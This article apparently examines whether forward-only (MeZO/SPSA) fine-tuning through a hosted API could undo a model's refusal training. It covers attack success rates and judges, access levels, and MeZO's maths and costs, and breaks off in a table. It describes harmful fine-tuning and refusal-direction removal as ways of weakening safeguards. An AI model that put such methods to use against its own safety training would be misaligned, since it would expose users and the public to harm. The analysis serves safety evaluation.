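# Can an API user undo a model's safety training with forward-only fine-tuning?

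## Hosted models, fine-tuning and safety training

Forward-only fine-tuning trains a language model further by repeatedly measuring how well it predicts a set of examples. It does not use backpropagation, the calculation that almost all training of such models relies on. Most people use a large language model through an interface (an API) run by a company, the host, that keeps the model on its own machines. Users send text and get text back, but cannot read or change the numbers that make up the model. Hosts usually train their models to refuse harmful requests, and some also let customers train a model further on their own examples. This further training can undo some of the refusals, so anyone assessing such an API needs to know what kinds of training it makes possible.

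### Weights, loss and gradients

A language model takes in text split into pieces called tokens and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that determine those probabilities, and a large model has billions of them. A forward pass is one run of the model from input to output.

Training needs a measure of error, called the loss. For a language model, this is usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, and 90% gives 0.11. Anyone who can see the probabilities of the correct tokens can therefore calculate the loss.

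A model with two weights can illustrate how training works. It predicts a number by computing 3 × *w*₁ + 1 × *w*₂, with *w*₁ = 1 and *w*₂ = 2, so the forward pass gives 5. If the right answer is 7, the squared-error loss is (5 − 7)² = 4. The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each weight, and each slope is the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases and the others stay fixed. Here the slopes are 2 × (5 − 7) × 3 = −12 for *w*₁ and 2 × (5 − 7) × 1 = −4 for *w*₂. Both are negative, so both weights should increase. Subtracting one hundredth of the gradient changes the weights to 1.12 and 2.04, which raises the prediction to 5.40 and lowers the loss to 2.56. Training repeats this step many times. Fine-tuning applies the same process to a model that has already been trained on a large amount of general text. It may change all the weights or only an adapter, a small set of added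 weights that are trained while the original ones stay fixed.

Backpropagation finds all the slopes in one sweep, using the chain rule of calculus to work back from the loss to the weights. The sweep reuses intermediate values from the forward pass (in the example, the inputs 3 and 1), so the machine has to keep them in memory. Malladi, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes*, found that training with backpropagation took up to twelve times as much memory as running the model. A single 80-gigabyte processor that could run a model with 30 billion weights could train one with only 2.7 billion using backpropagation.

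Another way to get the slope is to change *w*₁ slightly in each direction and compare the losses. With *w*₁ at 1.01 and *w*₂ unchanged, the prediction is 5.03 and the loss is 3.8809. With *w*₁ at 0.99, the loss is 4.1209. The difference, −0.24, divided by the 0.02 between the two settings, is −12, the same slope that calculus gave. This takes only two forward passes, but it requires changing *w*₁ twice.

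### What safety training changes

A model trained only on general text will continue harmful text as readily as any other text. Safety training comes later and teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. It changes the same weights with the same kind of training step. Many hosts also run separate programs that filter the model's inputs and outputs, and changing the model's weights does not change these filters.

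Safety training seems to change rather little in a model. According to *ShallowDefend* (2026), current safety-trained models differ from their versions without safety training almost exclusively in the first few tokens of a response, where a refusal would begin. The mechanism inside the model also looks concentrated. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) collects evidence from three groups. One described refusal as a single direction in the model's internal activity, another traced safety behaviour in Llama models to 50 attention heads (the components that pass information between tokens), and a third attributed over 90% of the causal effect to as few as 5% of the neurons.

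When fine-tuning on harmful examples weakens a model's refusals, the change also appears at the start of its responses. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) examined the upper half of Llama-3.1-8B's layers at the first six positions of its responses, using a technique that reads a provisional next-token prediction from each layer. In the safety-trained model, the later layers' predictions leaned towards words of refusal. After harmful fine-tuning with no defence in place, they leaned towards words of agreement and code. This result comes from one small model and may not hold for others. The concentration of safety training's effect in the first few tokens also does not seem inevitable. *ShallowDefend* describes a design in which training spreads the effect over an assessment that the model writes before it answers or refuses.

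If refusals depend on so little, a modest change to the weights could plausibly remove them, but not every training method will necessarily find that change. A method that uses only losses has less information than backpropagation, and the only way to find out how much it weakens refusals is to test them directly.

Weakening safety training means changing the weights so that the model answers harmful requests it would previously have refused. The effect varies in degree, so it needs a numerical measure.

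### Attack success rate

The usual number is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing. *ACTR* (2026), a work on safety across languages, writes it as

ASR = (1/|D|) × Σ I(Q),

where D is the set of test requests, |D| is how many there are, and the sum runs over every request Q in the set. I(Q) is 1 if the response fulfils the harmful intent of the request and 0 if the model refuses. A model that complies with 12 requests out of 200 scores 6%.

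The definition leaves a gap, since a response can neither refuse a request nor answer it. Researchers call whatever classifies such responses the judge. It may be a list of refusal phrases, a trained classifier, a second language model with written instructions, or a person. The choice of judge can affect the measured success rate more than any other factor. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested one family of attacks with 50 requests on each of three models, or 150 cases. A judge that looked only for refusal phrases counted 144 successes (96.0%), a trained classifier counted 94, and a language model that scored how specific and convincing each answer was counted 4 (2.7%). On one of the models, 31 of the 50 responses that the researchers reviewed only translated the request, without refusing or answering it.

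This gap is a particular problem when the attack changes the model's weights. Failed training can leave a model that produces nonsense, which a phrase-matching judge would score as fully compliant because it contains no refusal phrases. Any claim that fine-tuning has weakened safety should therefore come with evidence that the model can still do ordinary tasks.

Better judges also disagree, though by less. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) applied eight judges from published studies to identical responses by two models under a prompt-based attack. The reported success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, while a human annotator's labels gave 4.2% for one model and 5.0% for the other. Two of the judges disagreed about which model was weaker. When a judge graded responses from 1 to 5, the success rate was 4.6% if a 3 counted as success and 1.3% if only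 a 5 did. The human labels came from a single person, so they are only a reference point.

The same experiment's other attack removed the refusal direction inside the model. Under every judge, it scored 58 to 91 percentage points higher than the prompt-based attack. So the judge could easily account for a three-point rise after fine-tuning, but not a sixty-point one.

The measured success rate also depends on the number of tries. If a model answers a given request with probability *p* on each try, the chance that it answers at least once in *K* independent tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the example of *p* = 0.01 and *K* = 392, for which the chance is 98%. They found one published comparison of a best-of-392 success rate with a single-try rate. The success rate isn't always near zero even when a model's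 safety training is intact. Nguyen and colleagues put 50 harmful requests, in their original wording, to such a model, Llama 2, a hundred times each, and the stricter judge found at least one successful answer to half of the requests.

Finally, a judge makes mistakes, and it may make different ones on different models. If α is the true rate, the expected measured rate is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

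where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge catches and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems with the same true rate of 50% and a judge that is right 80% of the time on both. The measured rates are 60% and 46%. They had prompting attacks in mind, but the arithmetic carries over. Fine-tuning alters how a model writes, so the same judge may err one way before it and another way after. The fair comparison uses the same requests, tries and judge on the model before and after training, with a check by hand on a sample of both.

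### Three powers that "access" runs together

Much of the writing on outsiders' access to models comes from the debate over auditing, and it classifies access as black-box, grey-box or white-box. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), black-box access means sending inputs and seeing outputs, grey-box access adds some view of the inner workings, and white-box access is full access, including fine-tuning. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) instead classes fine-tuning on custom data as grey-box, along with reading the log-probabilities of output tokens, and counts fine-tuning as white-box only when users design their own loss. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses "grey-box" for the position of a business that deploys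 someone else's model and holds its logs and prompts but not its weights. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes levels of access that run from the output through the raw scores to the hidden layers, all of which let users read from the model but not change its weights.

These schemes may serve auditors well enough. For the present purpose they are too coarse, because a user with "grey-box access" might be able to train the model or might only be able to look at it. Three powers need separating:

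- **Choosing the weights.** The user decides at which weights the host measures a loss. In the small example, this is the power to have *w*₁ stand at 1.01 and then at 0.99.
- **Reading the loss.** The user gets back the loss on chosen examples, or probabilities from which to compute it.
- **Having changed weights served.** After training, the model that answers requests runs on the new weights.

An interface can grant any of these without the others. One that returns log-probabilities for text the user chooses lets the user compute the loss, but only at weights the host has set. In a managed fine-tuning job, the host trains the model on examples the user uploads and then serves the updated weights, which the user has influenced only through those examples.

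A provider can keep serving fine-tuned models after it stops letting customers train new ones. OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning, according to its *Deprecations* page. Organisations that had never used it lost the option on May 7, 2026, and the remaining active customers will be unable to start new jobs from January 6, 2027. Models that customers have already tuned stay available until OpenAI retires their base model.

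Other hosts give customers much more access. Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) describes a service in which the customer's own code supplies the data, the training loop and the loss, while the company manages the processors and stores the checkpoints. One call computes gradients and another updates the weights. A customer has little reason to use forward-only training there, since the host runs backpropagation on request. Casper and colleagues describe even broader "de facto white-box" access, in which a user may run any process on a model but may not copy its weights. Such a user would hold all three powers even though the model never leaves the host's machines. What a user can do to a hosted model therefore depends largely on which of these powers its interface grants.

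### The question

Malladi and colleagues showed that a method called MeZO can fine-tune a language model using only forward passes, with no more memory than it takes to run the model. Outside users trigger forward passes whenever they query a hosted model. This raises the concern that anyone who can query a model and see a loss might also be able to train it, and so remove its refusals, whether or not the host offers fine-tuning.

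The worry assumes that fine-tuning without backpropagation can also be done without write access to the weights. Malladi and colleagues held the weights of the models they worked with, so their results do not test this assumption. The small example does not test it either, because someone set the value of *w*₁ for each of the two forward passes.

Forward-only training removes the need for backpropagation, but does it also remove the need to write to the weights, both while measuring losses and when serving the finished model? If not, we need to know which interfaces write to the weights for an outside user. Where one does, the remaining question is whether updates based only on loss measurements can raise the model's attack success rate while leaving it working.

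## How a model can be trained with forward passes alone

Shifting *w*₁ up and then down took two forward passes and gave the slope for one weight. Doing this for every weight in a model with 13 billion weights would take 26 billion forward passes per training step. Forward-only training instead shifts all the weights at once, first in a random direction and then in the opposite direction, and uses the two losses to estimate the whole gradient.

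### The SPSA estimate

Researchers call this estimate SPSA, short for simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation. In the form used for language models, it is

ĝ = { [L(θ + εz) − L(θ − εz)] / 2ε } × z.

θ is the list of all the weights being trained, and L(θ) is the model's loss on a batch of examples with those weights. The direction z has one random number for each weight, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The small positive number ε sets the size of the shift. The part in curly brackets is a single number, the projected gradient, which estimates how steeply the loss rises along z. Multiplying it by z gives ĝ, an estimated slope for every weight. Both losses must come from the same examples, or their difference would partly reflect the change of examples.

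For example, the loss L = a² + 3b², with weights a and b, has the gradient (2a, 6b), which is (2, 6) at a = 1 and b = 1. With ε = 0.1 and the random direction (1, −1), the loss is 3.64 at (1.1, 0.9) and 4.44 at (0.9, 1.1). The projected gradient is therefore (3.64 − 4.44) / 0.2 = −4, and multiplying it by the direction gives the estimate (−4, 4). With the direction (1, 1), the losses are 4.84 and 3.24, so the projected gradient is 8 and the estimate is (8, 8). Neither estimate is close to (2, 6), and the first has the wrong sign for a, but their average is exactly (2, 6).

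When each entry of z is either 1 or −1, there are four possible directions, and opposite ones give the same estimate. The average is exact because these two directions therefore cover every case. With normally distributed entries, the average only approaches the gradient over many draws. Chen (2021) analyzes the general case in *Theoretical Study and Comparison of SPSA and RDSA Algorithms with Different Perturbations*. For a small shift, the projected gradient is close to g₁z₁ + g₂z₂ + …, where the g's are the true slopes. Multiplying this sum by z₁ gives the estimate for the first weight, which is g₁z₁² plus terms such as g₂z₂z₁. On average z₁² equals 1 and z₂z₁ equals 0, so only g₁ remains. The estimate also has a small systematic error proportional to ε², which is zero for a quadratic loss like the one above.

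Even a poor estimate can lower the loss. With a learning rate (the fraction of the gradient to subtract) of 0.01, the estimate (−4, 4) moves the weights from (1, 1) to (1.04, 0.96), and the loss falls from 4 to 3.85. The weight a moved the wrong way, but b moved the right way and affects the loss more. The true gradient would have lowered the loss further, to 3.61. In general, a small enough step changes the loss on those examples by about −η × (projected gradient)², where η is the learning rate, and this is never positive. With billions of weights the estimate is far noisier, which affects how many steps training needs.

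### From Spall to MeZO

The method, SPSA, comes from control engineering. *Multivariate stochastic approximation using a simultaneous perturbation gradient approximation* (Spall, 1992) introduced it for minimising a function when only noisy measurements of its value are available. It was later used to time traffic signals, where nobody has a formula linking the timings to the flow of cars. *An Overview of the Simultaneous Perturbation Method for Efficient Optimization* (Spall, 1998) also described a simulated wastewater plant controlled by a neural network with 412 weights. Shifting the weights one at a time took 824 loss measurements per step, or 65,920 over 80 steps, while SPSA took two per step, or 160 in total. After the first few steps, the two methods reached similar accuracy at each step.

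In its last step, Spall's formula divides the loss difference by each weight's own random shift, while the language-model version above multiplies by it. The two give the same result when every entry is 1 or −1, so the worked example fits both. With normally distributed entries, some fall very close to zero, and dividing by them gives enormous values. Spall therefore ruled out the normal distribution and recommended 1 and −1.

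Malladi and colleagues wanted normally distributed directions for MeZO, their memory-efficient zeroth-order optimiser (zeroth-order methods use loss values but no derivatives), so they multiplied by z and noted the change in a footnote. Chen classes the multiplying version as a separate method, random-direction stochastic approximation, but language-model researchers still call it SPSA.

Normally distributed directions may be less efficient. *Adaptive system optimization using random directions stochastic approximation* (2015) calculates that the multiplying version with normal draws needs three times as many measurements as Spall's version with 1 and −1 to reach the same accuracy. That figure describes long-run behaviour, so it may not apply to language models. Spall's proof of convergence assumes that the shift and the learning rate both shrink towards zero, while Malladi and colleagues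 kept both fixed and stopped after a set number of steps.

Before 2023, deep-learning researchers had used such methods to find inputs that fool a model or to tune a model's input, but not to train all the weights of a large language model. Classical theory suggested that the number of steps would grow in proportion to the number of weights. MeZO has since become the standard point of comparison. *GRZO* (2026) calls it the canonical method and reports one that outperforms it.

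### One MeZO step

Each step starts with a batch of examples and a random seed, the number that initializes a random number generator. The table shows one step for the two-weight loss, again with the direction (1, −1), ε = 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.01.

| Operation | Weights afterwards | Loss measured |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (1, 1) | – |
| Add εz to the weights | (1.1, 0.9) | 3.64 |
| Subtract 2εz | (0.9, 1.1) | 4.44 |
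| Add εz, restoring the original weights | (1, 1) | – |
| Subtract learning rate × projected gradient × z | (1.04, 0.96) | – |

The procedure changes the weights four times. The first two changes set up the loss measurements, the third restores the starting weights, and the fourth is the update that is kept. Each change is made in place, so the machine never holds a second copy of the model.

All four writes use the same z, which has as many entries as the model has trained weights. Storing it would double the memory needed. MeZO stores only the seed, because a random number generator started from the same seed always produces the same sequence. At each write, it restarts the generator and produces z one entry at a time, applying each entry to the corresponding weight and then discarding it. Handling a whole block of weights at a time is faster but takes extra memory the size of the largest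 block, which is 0.86 gigabytes for a model with 66 billion weights.

In *Simultaneous Computation and Memory Efficient Zeroth-Order Optimizer for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024) timed MeZO on a 13-billion-weight model and found that shifting and updating the weights took more than half the time in each step. They sped it up by leaving most layers untouched in each step, though the remaining layers still had to change before each measurement. MeZO can also train an adapter alone, in which case it writes only to the adapter's weights.

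Forward-only training still requires writing to the weights. If the weights stay fixed, the user can't measure L(θ + εz) and L(θ − εz). Measuring the loss twice on the same examples gives the same number, apart from any noise in the host's computation, so the difference contains no information about the gradient.

Tuning a prompt for a model behind an API changes numbers in the input, which the user supplies, and leaves the model's weights as they were. *Variance-reduced Zeroth-Order Methods for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (Gautam, Park and colleagues, 2024) mentions this kind of tuning as future work and lists black-box access to a language model among the settings that suit forward-only methods. Such descriptions can make the method sound more widely applicable than it is.

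Measuring the loss once per step instead of twice still requires writing to the weights, and it works less well. Malladi and colleagues tried a variant that takes one measurement at shifted weights and compares it with the previous step's. On TREC, a task of sorting questions by topic, the two-measurement method reached 92.7% accuracy after 20,000 steps. The one-measurement variant reached 73.0% with the same total number of forward passes.

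### What the memory saving covers

MeZO needs only a small, nearly constant amount of memory beyond what running the model takes, so its total memory use grows with the size of the model. In Malladi and colleagues' measurements on the OPT family of models, MeZO used 26 gigabytes for 13 billion weights, 58 for 30 billion and 128 for 66 billion.

The confusion may come from the MeZO paper. One appendix compares what different ways of computing a gradient have to store, and it lists MeZO's memory use as O(1), meaning constant. Another appendix reports 328 megabytes for MeZO and 24,156 for backpropagation on RoBERTa-large, a model with 350 million weights. Both figures leave out the weights themselves.

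When the memory for the weights is included, the saving is smaller but still large. Training all the weights of the 13-billion-weight model with Adam, a widely used first-order method, took 316 gigabytes, which is where the twelvefold figure comes from. For the 1.3-billion-weight model, Adam took 27 gigabytes and MeZO took 4, a factor of about seven. MeZO could train the 30-billion-weight model on one 80-gigabyte processor, while Adam needed eight of them.

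These comparisons favour MeZO somewhat, because the tests left out memory-saving options for backpropagation, such as gradient checkpointing, which discards intermediate values from the forward pass and recalculates them when needed. A theoretical analysis in *On-Device Fine-Tuning via Backprop-Free Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2025) finds that checkpointing cuts MeZO's memory advantage to a factor of about five for long inputs, and that this factor approaches two as a model's layers get wider. *AGZO* (2026) puts the usual saving at roughly a factor of four. The saving benefits whoever runs the model. An outside user of a hosted model doesn't need it, because the host supplies the machines.

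### The 2023 experiments

Malladi and colleagues' main experiment used OPT-13B, an openly available model with 13 billion weights and no safety training. For each of 11 language tasks, they used 1,000 examples for training, 500 for validation and 1,000 for testing. They ran MeZO for 20,000 steps and Adam for 625. The scores below are percentages of correct answers, except for SQuAD and DROP, where they are F1 scores, which measure how closely the words in the model's answer match those in the correct one. The MeZO column gives the best result from three versions, which trained either all the weights, a LoRA adapter or a prefix (a small set of added values that the model treats as earlier context).

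| Task | What the model does | Before training | MeZO, best version | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Judges whether a review is positive | 58.8 | 91.4 | 92.0 |
| RTE | Decides whether one text implies another | 59.6 | 70.8 | 70.8 |
| CB | The same, with "maybe" allowed | 46.4 | 69.6 | 83.9 |
| BoolQ | Answers yes-or-no questions on a passage | 59.0 | 73.8 | 77.1 |
| WSC | Works out what a pronoun refers to | 38.5 | 64.4 | 63.5 |
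| WIC | Compares a word's meaning in two sentences | 55.0 | 61.1 | 70.1 |
| MultiRC | Judges proposed answers about a passage | 46.9 | 63.7 | 71.1 |
| COPA | Picks a likely cause or effect | 80.0 | 88.0 | 79.0 |
| ReCoRD | Fills a gap in a statement about a passage | 81.2 | 81.7 | 74.1 |
| SQuAD | Writes an answer found in a passage | 46.2 | 84.7 | 84.9 |
| DROP | Answers questions that need reasoning over a passage | 14.6 | 31.4 | 31.3 |

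MeZO came within one percentage point of Adam, or beat it, on seven of the 11 tasks. This is impressive for a method that gets one number from each pair of forward passes, but the count slightly overstates MeZO's success. It uses the best version of MeZO for each task. If only the version that trains all the weights is counted, the total drops to six, because the RTE score falls to 66.1. On COPA and ReCoRD, Adam did worse than the untrained model, so beating it there is little evidence that MeZO works well. On WSC, Adam, full-weight MeZO and a simple classifier trained on the model's internal values all scored exactly 63.5. Larger models trained with MeZO got the same score, so these models may just have been giving the more common answer every time. That leaves four tasks where MeZO clearly matched a successful Adam run: SST-2, RTE, SQuAD and DROP. On CB, MeZO scored 14 points below Adam.

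The results show that changing the weights helped. MeZO's best version beat in-context learning, which puts worked examples in the prompt without changing the weights, on ten of the 11 tasks. Wang and colleagues reran MeZO on eight of the tasks and got a similar average, 74.2 against the original 73.8. But their RTE score was almost five points higher than the original, so small differences on a single task don't mean much.

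Malladi and colleagues also trained models with 30 billion and 66 billion weights on six tasks, but did not run Adam for comparison because of the cost. The larger model reached 93.6% on SST-2, but its RTE score fell from 67.2% before training to 66.4% after. Training all of its weights on SQuAD failed with the settings they tried. Other researchers have since used newer models, such as Qwen-3 8B and Ministral-3 14B Instruct in *On Adaptivity in Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2026).

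All of this depended on prompts, which here are fixed templates that turn each task into predicting a word. For SST-2, the template follows the review with "It was" and a blank, which the model fills with "great" or "terrible". Malladi and colleagues tested MeZO on RoBERTa-large with and without templates, using 16 training examples per class. Without templates, accuracy fell from 89.6% to 51.9% on SST-2, close to the 50% expected from guessing, and from 65.1% to 34.8% on SNLI, which has three possible answers. They attribute this to the template keeping the task close to what the model learned from general text, so that training has less to change.

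Gautam and colleagues found a similar weakness on other models. Without templates, MeZO brought OPT-2.7B to 61% on SST-2, while first-order training reached 98%. On RoBERTa-large, the figures were 56% and 96%. Their own forward-only method, which reduces noise by regularly measuring losses on the whole training set, reached 84% on RoBERTa-large but needed more memory than MeZO. Forward-only training can therefore depend less on templates than MeZO does, but MeZO's dependence on them is a reason not to assume it will work on a new kind of task. None of the 11 tasks involved refusing requests.

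### Training on a score instead of a loss

Because MeZO uses only the difference between two measurements, it can train on quantities that backpropagation can't handle, such as accuracy. A tiny change to the weights usually leaves every answer the same, so the slope of accuracy is zero almost everywhere. A larger change can alter some answers, and then the two measurements differ.

Malladi and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large to maximize accuracy on four tasks, with 512 examples per class. This worked nearly as well as the usual loss on SST-2 (92.7% against 93.3%) but much worse on TREC (68.6% against 94.3%). Both results were well above the model's scores before this training, which were 79.0% on SST-2 and 32.0% on TREC. The researchers suggested that human preferences might be another suitable objective.

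A more recent attempt to train on rewards went badly. *Trust the Direction, Search the Step* (2026) adapts MeZO to a form of reinforcement learning in which a program rewards the model according to whether its answers are correct. In two settings, all three runs started with some correct answers and ended with none. The paper suggests random updates, weak reward signals and sensitivity to the learning rate as possible causes, but does not isolate any of them. It tests only one adaptation, so others might do better. For now, the evidence for training on the ordinary loss is much stronger.

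### Storing a whole run in under 0.1 megabytes

At each step, MeZO changes the weights by the learning rate times the projected gradient times z, which can be regenerated from the seed. A record of a run therefore needs only the projected gradient from each step and one starting seed, from which the generator derives the seed for each step. At two bytes each, 20,000 projected gradients take up 0.04 megabytes. The size of the record depends on the number of steps, not on the size of the model, so it is the same even for a model with 66 billion weights. For a model of that size, Malladi and colleagues give 38 megabytes for a LoRA adapter and 12 megabytes for a trained prefix.

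Applying the saved changes to the original weights in order rebuilds the trained model. This requires the same random number generator and learning rate, but no forward passes or training examples, because the projected gradients already contain the examples' influence. *AdaMeZO* (2026) describes a variant that also regenerates recent updates during training from saved seeds and projected gradients, so that each step can build on earlier ones without storing them in full.

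The saved record is useless without the original weights. But two parties who both have those weights can communicate a change to every weight in the model by sending only a seed and a single number. Some shared training schemes rely on this.

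## How noisy the gradient estimate is and how many steps it needs

In the two-weight example, neither estimate was close to the true gradient of (2, 6), although their average matched it exactly. MeZO normally uses one random direction per step, so each update has the full error of a single estimate. With billions of weights, that error is very large, and classical theory predicts that training will be too slow to be practical. In the 2023 experiments, MeZO ran for 32 to 100 times as many steps as first-order training, far below the factor of billions that the theory suggests.

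### The size of the error

Shrinking ε removes the small systematic error, leaving the estimate unbiased, meaning that its average over all directions equals the gradient. The random error stays the same size because it comes from the choice of direction. Bystrov, Medyakov and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-order Parameter-free Optimization for LMO-based Methods*, warn that dividing by a very small ε can make the estimate unstable. Malladi and colleagues found that the choice of ε made little difference among the values they tried.

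For small ε, the estimate is (g · z)z, where g is the true gradient and g · z stands for g₁z₁ + g₂z₂ + …, the slope along z. If every entry of z is 1 or −1, the squared length of z is d, the number of weights, so the estimate's squared length is d(g · z)². The average of (g · z)² is the squared length of g, because the cross terms cancel. So the estimate's squared length is, on average, d times the gradient's. In the example, the estimates (−4, 4) and (8, 8) have squared lengths of 32 and 128, which average 80, twice the true gradient's 40.

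Averaging the estimates from several directions reduces the error, but slowly. The average squared distance between a single estimate and the gradient is d − 1 times the gradient's squared length (in the example, 40 for either estimate). Averaging n independent estimates divides this by n. Adding back the gradient's own squared length gives the formula that Malladi and colleagues prove:

E‖ĝ‖² = [(d + n − 1) / n] × E‖g‖²,

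where E means the average and ‖ ‖ the length. Their proof uses directions of fixed length √d. For the normally distributed directions in their experiments, the factor works out at (d + n + 1) / n. That is 4 instead of 2 in the two-weight example, but the difference is negligible for a large model.

For a model with 13 billion weights, a gradient estimate from one direction is typically about 114,000 times as long as the gradient and almost perpendicular to it. Reducing the estimate's average squared length to twice the gradient's would take about 13 billion directions, or 26 billion forward passes, as many as shifting the weights one at a time would take.

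Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse MeZO*, measured how this noise affects individual steps. They computed each update from 16 examples and checked the loss on those examples and on 16 others. The update lowered the loss about 90% of the time on the examples used to compute it, but only about 50% of the time on the others.

A model can still learn with a success rate near 50%. Suppose the gradients of two batches have a cosine similarity of 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. A small enough first-order step on one batch will always lower the loss on the other. A forward-only step lowers it only if the loss slopes the same way along z for both batches, which happens about 53% of the time. At the same learning rate, both methods give the same average improvement, but forward-only steps also cause much larger random changes in the loss, which cancel out only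 over many steps.

### The classical prediction

Long, noisy updates force training to take small steps. For a small learning rate η, a step lowers the loss by about η‖g‖² on average. But the loss is curved, so a step that goes too far can raise it again. The standard bound on the expected change in loss is

−η‖g‖² + ½ η² ℓ E‖ĝ‖²,

where ℓ is the largest curvature of the loss in any direction. If E‖ĝ‖² is d times larger, the learning rate has to be about d times smaller to keep the second term under control, and each step then achieves about d times less.

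Older convergence results also imply that the number of steps grows with the number of weights, d. For smooth, bowl-shaped losses, *Zeroth-order parallel sampling* (2026) gives the number of steps, using one direction per step, as proportional to κ × d × log(1/δ), where κ measures how unevenly curved the loss is and δ is the error to reach. Using the exact gradient removes the factor d. Taken literally, this means a first-order run of 625 steps on a 13-billion-weight model would correspond to about 8 trillion forward-only steps, but MeZO got its results on a model of that size in 20,000.

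Liu and colleagues observed this sensitivity to step size in practice. On RTE, doubling MeZO's learning rate made training diverge, while first-order training remained stable at the larger rate.

### Effective rank

The classical bound is weak because it treats the loss as if it curved as sharply in every direction as it does in the sharpest one. Suppose we add 98 weights that have no effect on the two-weight loss, a² + 3b². The estimate now has 100 entries, and its average squared length rises from 80 to 4,000. But the extra entries move only the added weights, so with the same random entries for a and b, every step changes the loss exactly as before and training is no slower.

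Effective rank captures this difference. The Hessian is the table of second derivatives of the loss, and its eigenvalues are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions. The effective rank is

r = (sum of the eigenvalues) / (largest eigenvalue).

The two-weight loss has curvatures of 2 and 6, so its effective rank is 8/6, or about 1.3. Adding 98 weights with zero curvature doesn't change it. The effective rank can be low even when no curvature is zero. *DPZero* (2023), a paper on private fine-tuning, gives the example of curvatures that fall off as ℓ, ℓ/2, ℓ/3 and so on. Their effective rank grows only with the logarithm of d, so for 13 billion weights it would be about 24.

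The loss along a random direction usually has about average curvature, so the method can work at much higher learning rates than the classical bound guarantees. In the example, the curvature term in the expected change is ½η² × 8 × 40 = 160η², where 8 is the sum of the curvatures. With 100 weights, the classical bound gives ½η² × 6 × 4,000 = 12,000η². The expected loss therefore falls for any learning rate below 0.25, but the classical bound guarantees this only below about 0.003.

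Malladi and colleagues turn this into a theorem about MeZO. They assume that, at each step, a single matrix bounds the curvature from above everywhere the update could reach, and that this matrix has an effective rank of at most r and no eigenvalue above ℓ. The expected change in loss is then at most

−η‖g‖² + ½ η² ℓ γ E‖g‖²,

where the last average is over batches of examples, and γ is (r + n + 1) / n for normally distributed directions, apart from a correction that is negligible for large models. With one direction, γ is r + 2. The learning rate and the progress per step both shrink by a factor of γ instead of d.

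A second result covers the whole run but needs stronger assumptions. The gradient must not become small while the loss is still far above its minimum, and the variation between examples must fade as the loss approaches that minimum. The number of steps is then proportional to (r/n + 1) times the number for first-order training without Adam's adjustments. Each step with n directions takes 2n forward passes, so the total number of passes is proportional to r + n. This is lowest at n = 1, which explains why MeZO uses one direction. With the total fixed at 10,000 forward passes on RoBERTa-large, using 16 directions instead of one changed accuracy from 89.6% to 90.4% on SST-2 and from 66.7% to 62.8% on TREC.

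### Whether the effective rank is really low

Malladi and colleagues did not measure the effective rank of their models, because doing so for a large language model would have required too much computation. They relied on earlier studies of other neural networks, in which most curvatures were close to zero and a few were much larger. They also cited work in which researchers successfully fine-tuned models by adjusting fewer than 200 numbers.

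Later papers don't fill this gap. *Elucidating Subspace Perturbation in Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2025) defends a weaker version of the assumption partly by claiming that prior work, including the MeZO paper, validated the original, which overstates what the MeZO paper did. *Learning Dynamics of Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2026) still describes the effective rank as requiring a lot of computation to obtain. *HessFormer* (2025) estimated the spread of curvatures in a DeepSeek model with 70 billion weights, but numerical errors limited its procedure to about ten iterations, so the estimate is coarse.

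Malladi and colleagues found that full-weight, LoRA and prefix training progressed at similar speeds over the first 5,000 steps on two tasks. If the number of trained weights determined the speed, as the classical theory predicts, LoRA and prefix training should have been far faster. This is indirect evidence against the classical prediction, but it doesn't show that speed depends on effective rank instead.

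*Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) studies a related method that trains a model using its scores at randomly shifted weights. Its runs worked at learning rates 1,000 to 10,000 times higher than worst-case curvature would allow, which the paper explains by average curvature. But it takes its curvature figures from other work and calls its predictions order-of-magnitude estimates, because nobody had checked them for the model and task it used.

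The theory plausibly explains why MeZO works, but it can't predict how many steps a new task will need. It also assumes that the model has, in effect, already trained on something close to the new task. Templates make this assumption reasonable for sorting film reviews. None of these papers measures the effective rank for a loss on examples meant to change a model's refusals.

### Steps and GPU-hours

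Malladi and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large for 100,000 steps with MeZO and 1,000 with first-order training, a ratio of 100. On OPT-13B the ratio was 32, with 20,000 steps against 625. They used fixed budgets and did not measure how many steps each method needed to reach the same accuracy. First-order training had mostly converged by the end, while MeZO could still improve with more steps. The ratios therefore probably understate the gap in steps needed, and they are not estimates of the effective rank.

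In the OPT-13B runs, MeZO took 20,000 steps with 16 examples each, so it went through the 1,000 training examples 320 times, compared with five times for Adam. Those steps required 40,000 loss measurements, which matters if a host limits queries.

Taking more steps doesn't necessarily increase computing time, because each step can take less time. MeZO skips the backward sweep. It also uses little memory, so a large model fits on fewer graphics processors (GPUs), which then spend less time exchanging data. Malladi and colleagues timed MeZO and Adam on models of several sizes. The last two columns below show their times per step multiplied by the number of GPUs and by the number of steps, which is 20,000 for MeZO and 625 for Adam.

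| Weights | MeZO, seconds per step (GPUs) | Adam, seconds per step (GPUs) | MeZO, GPU-hours | Adam, GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 0.815 (1) | 0.784 (1) | 4.5 | 0.14 |
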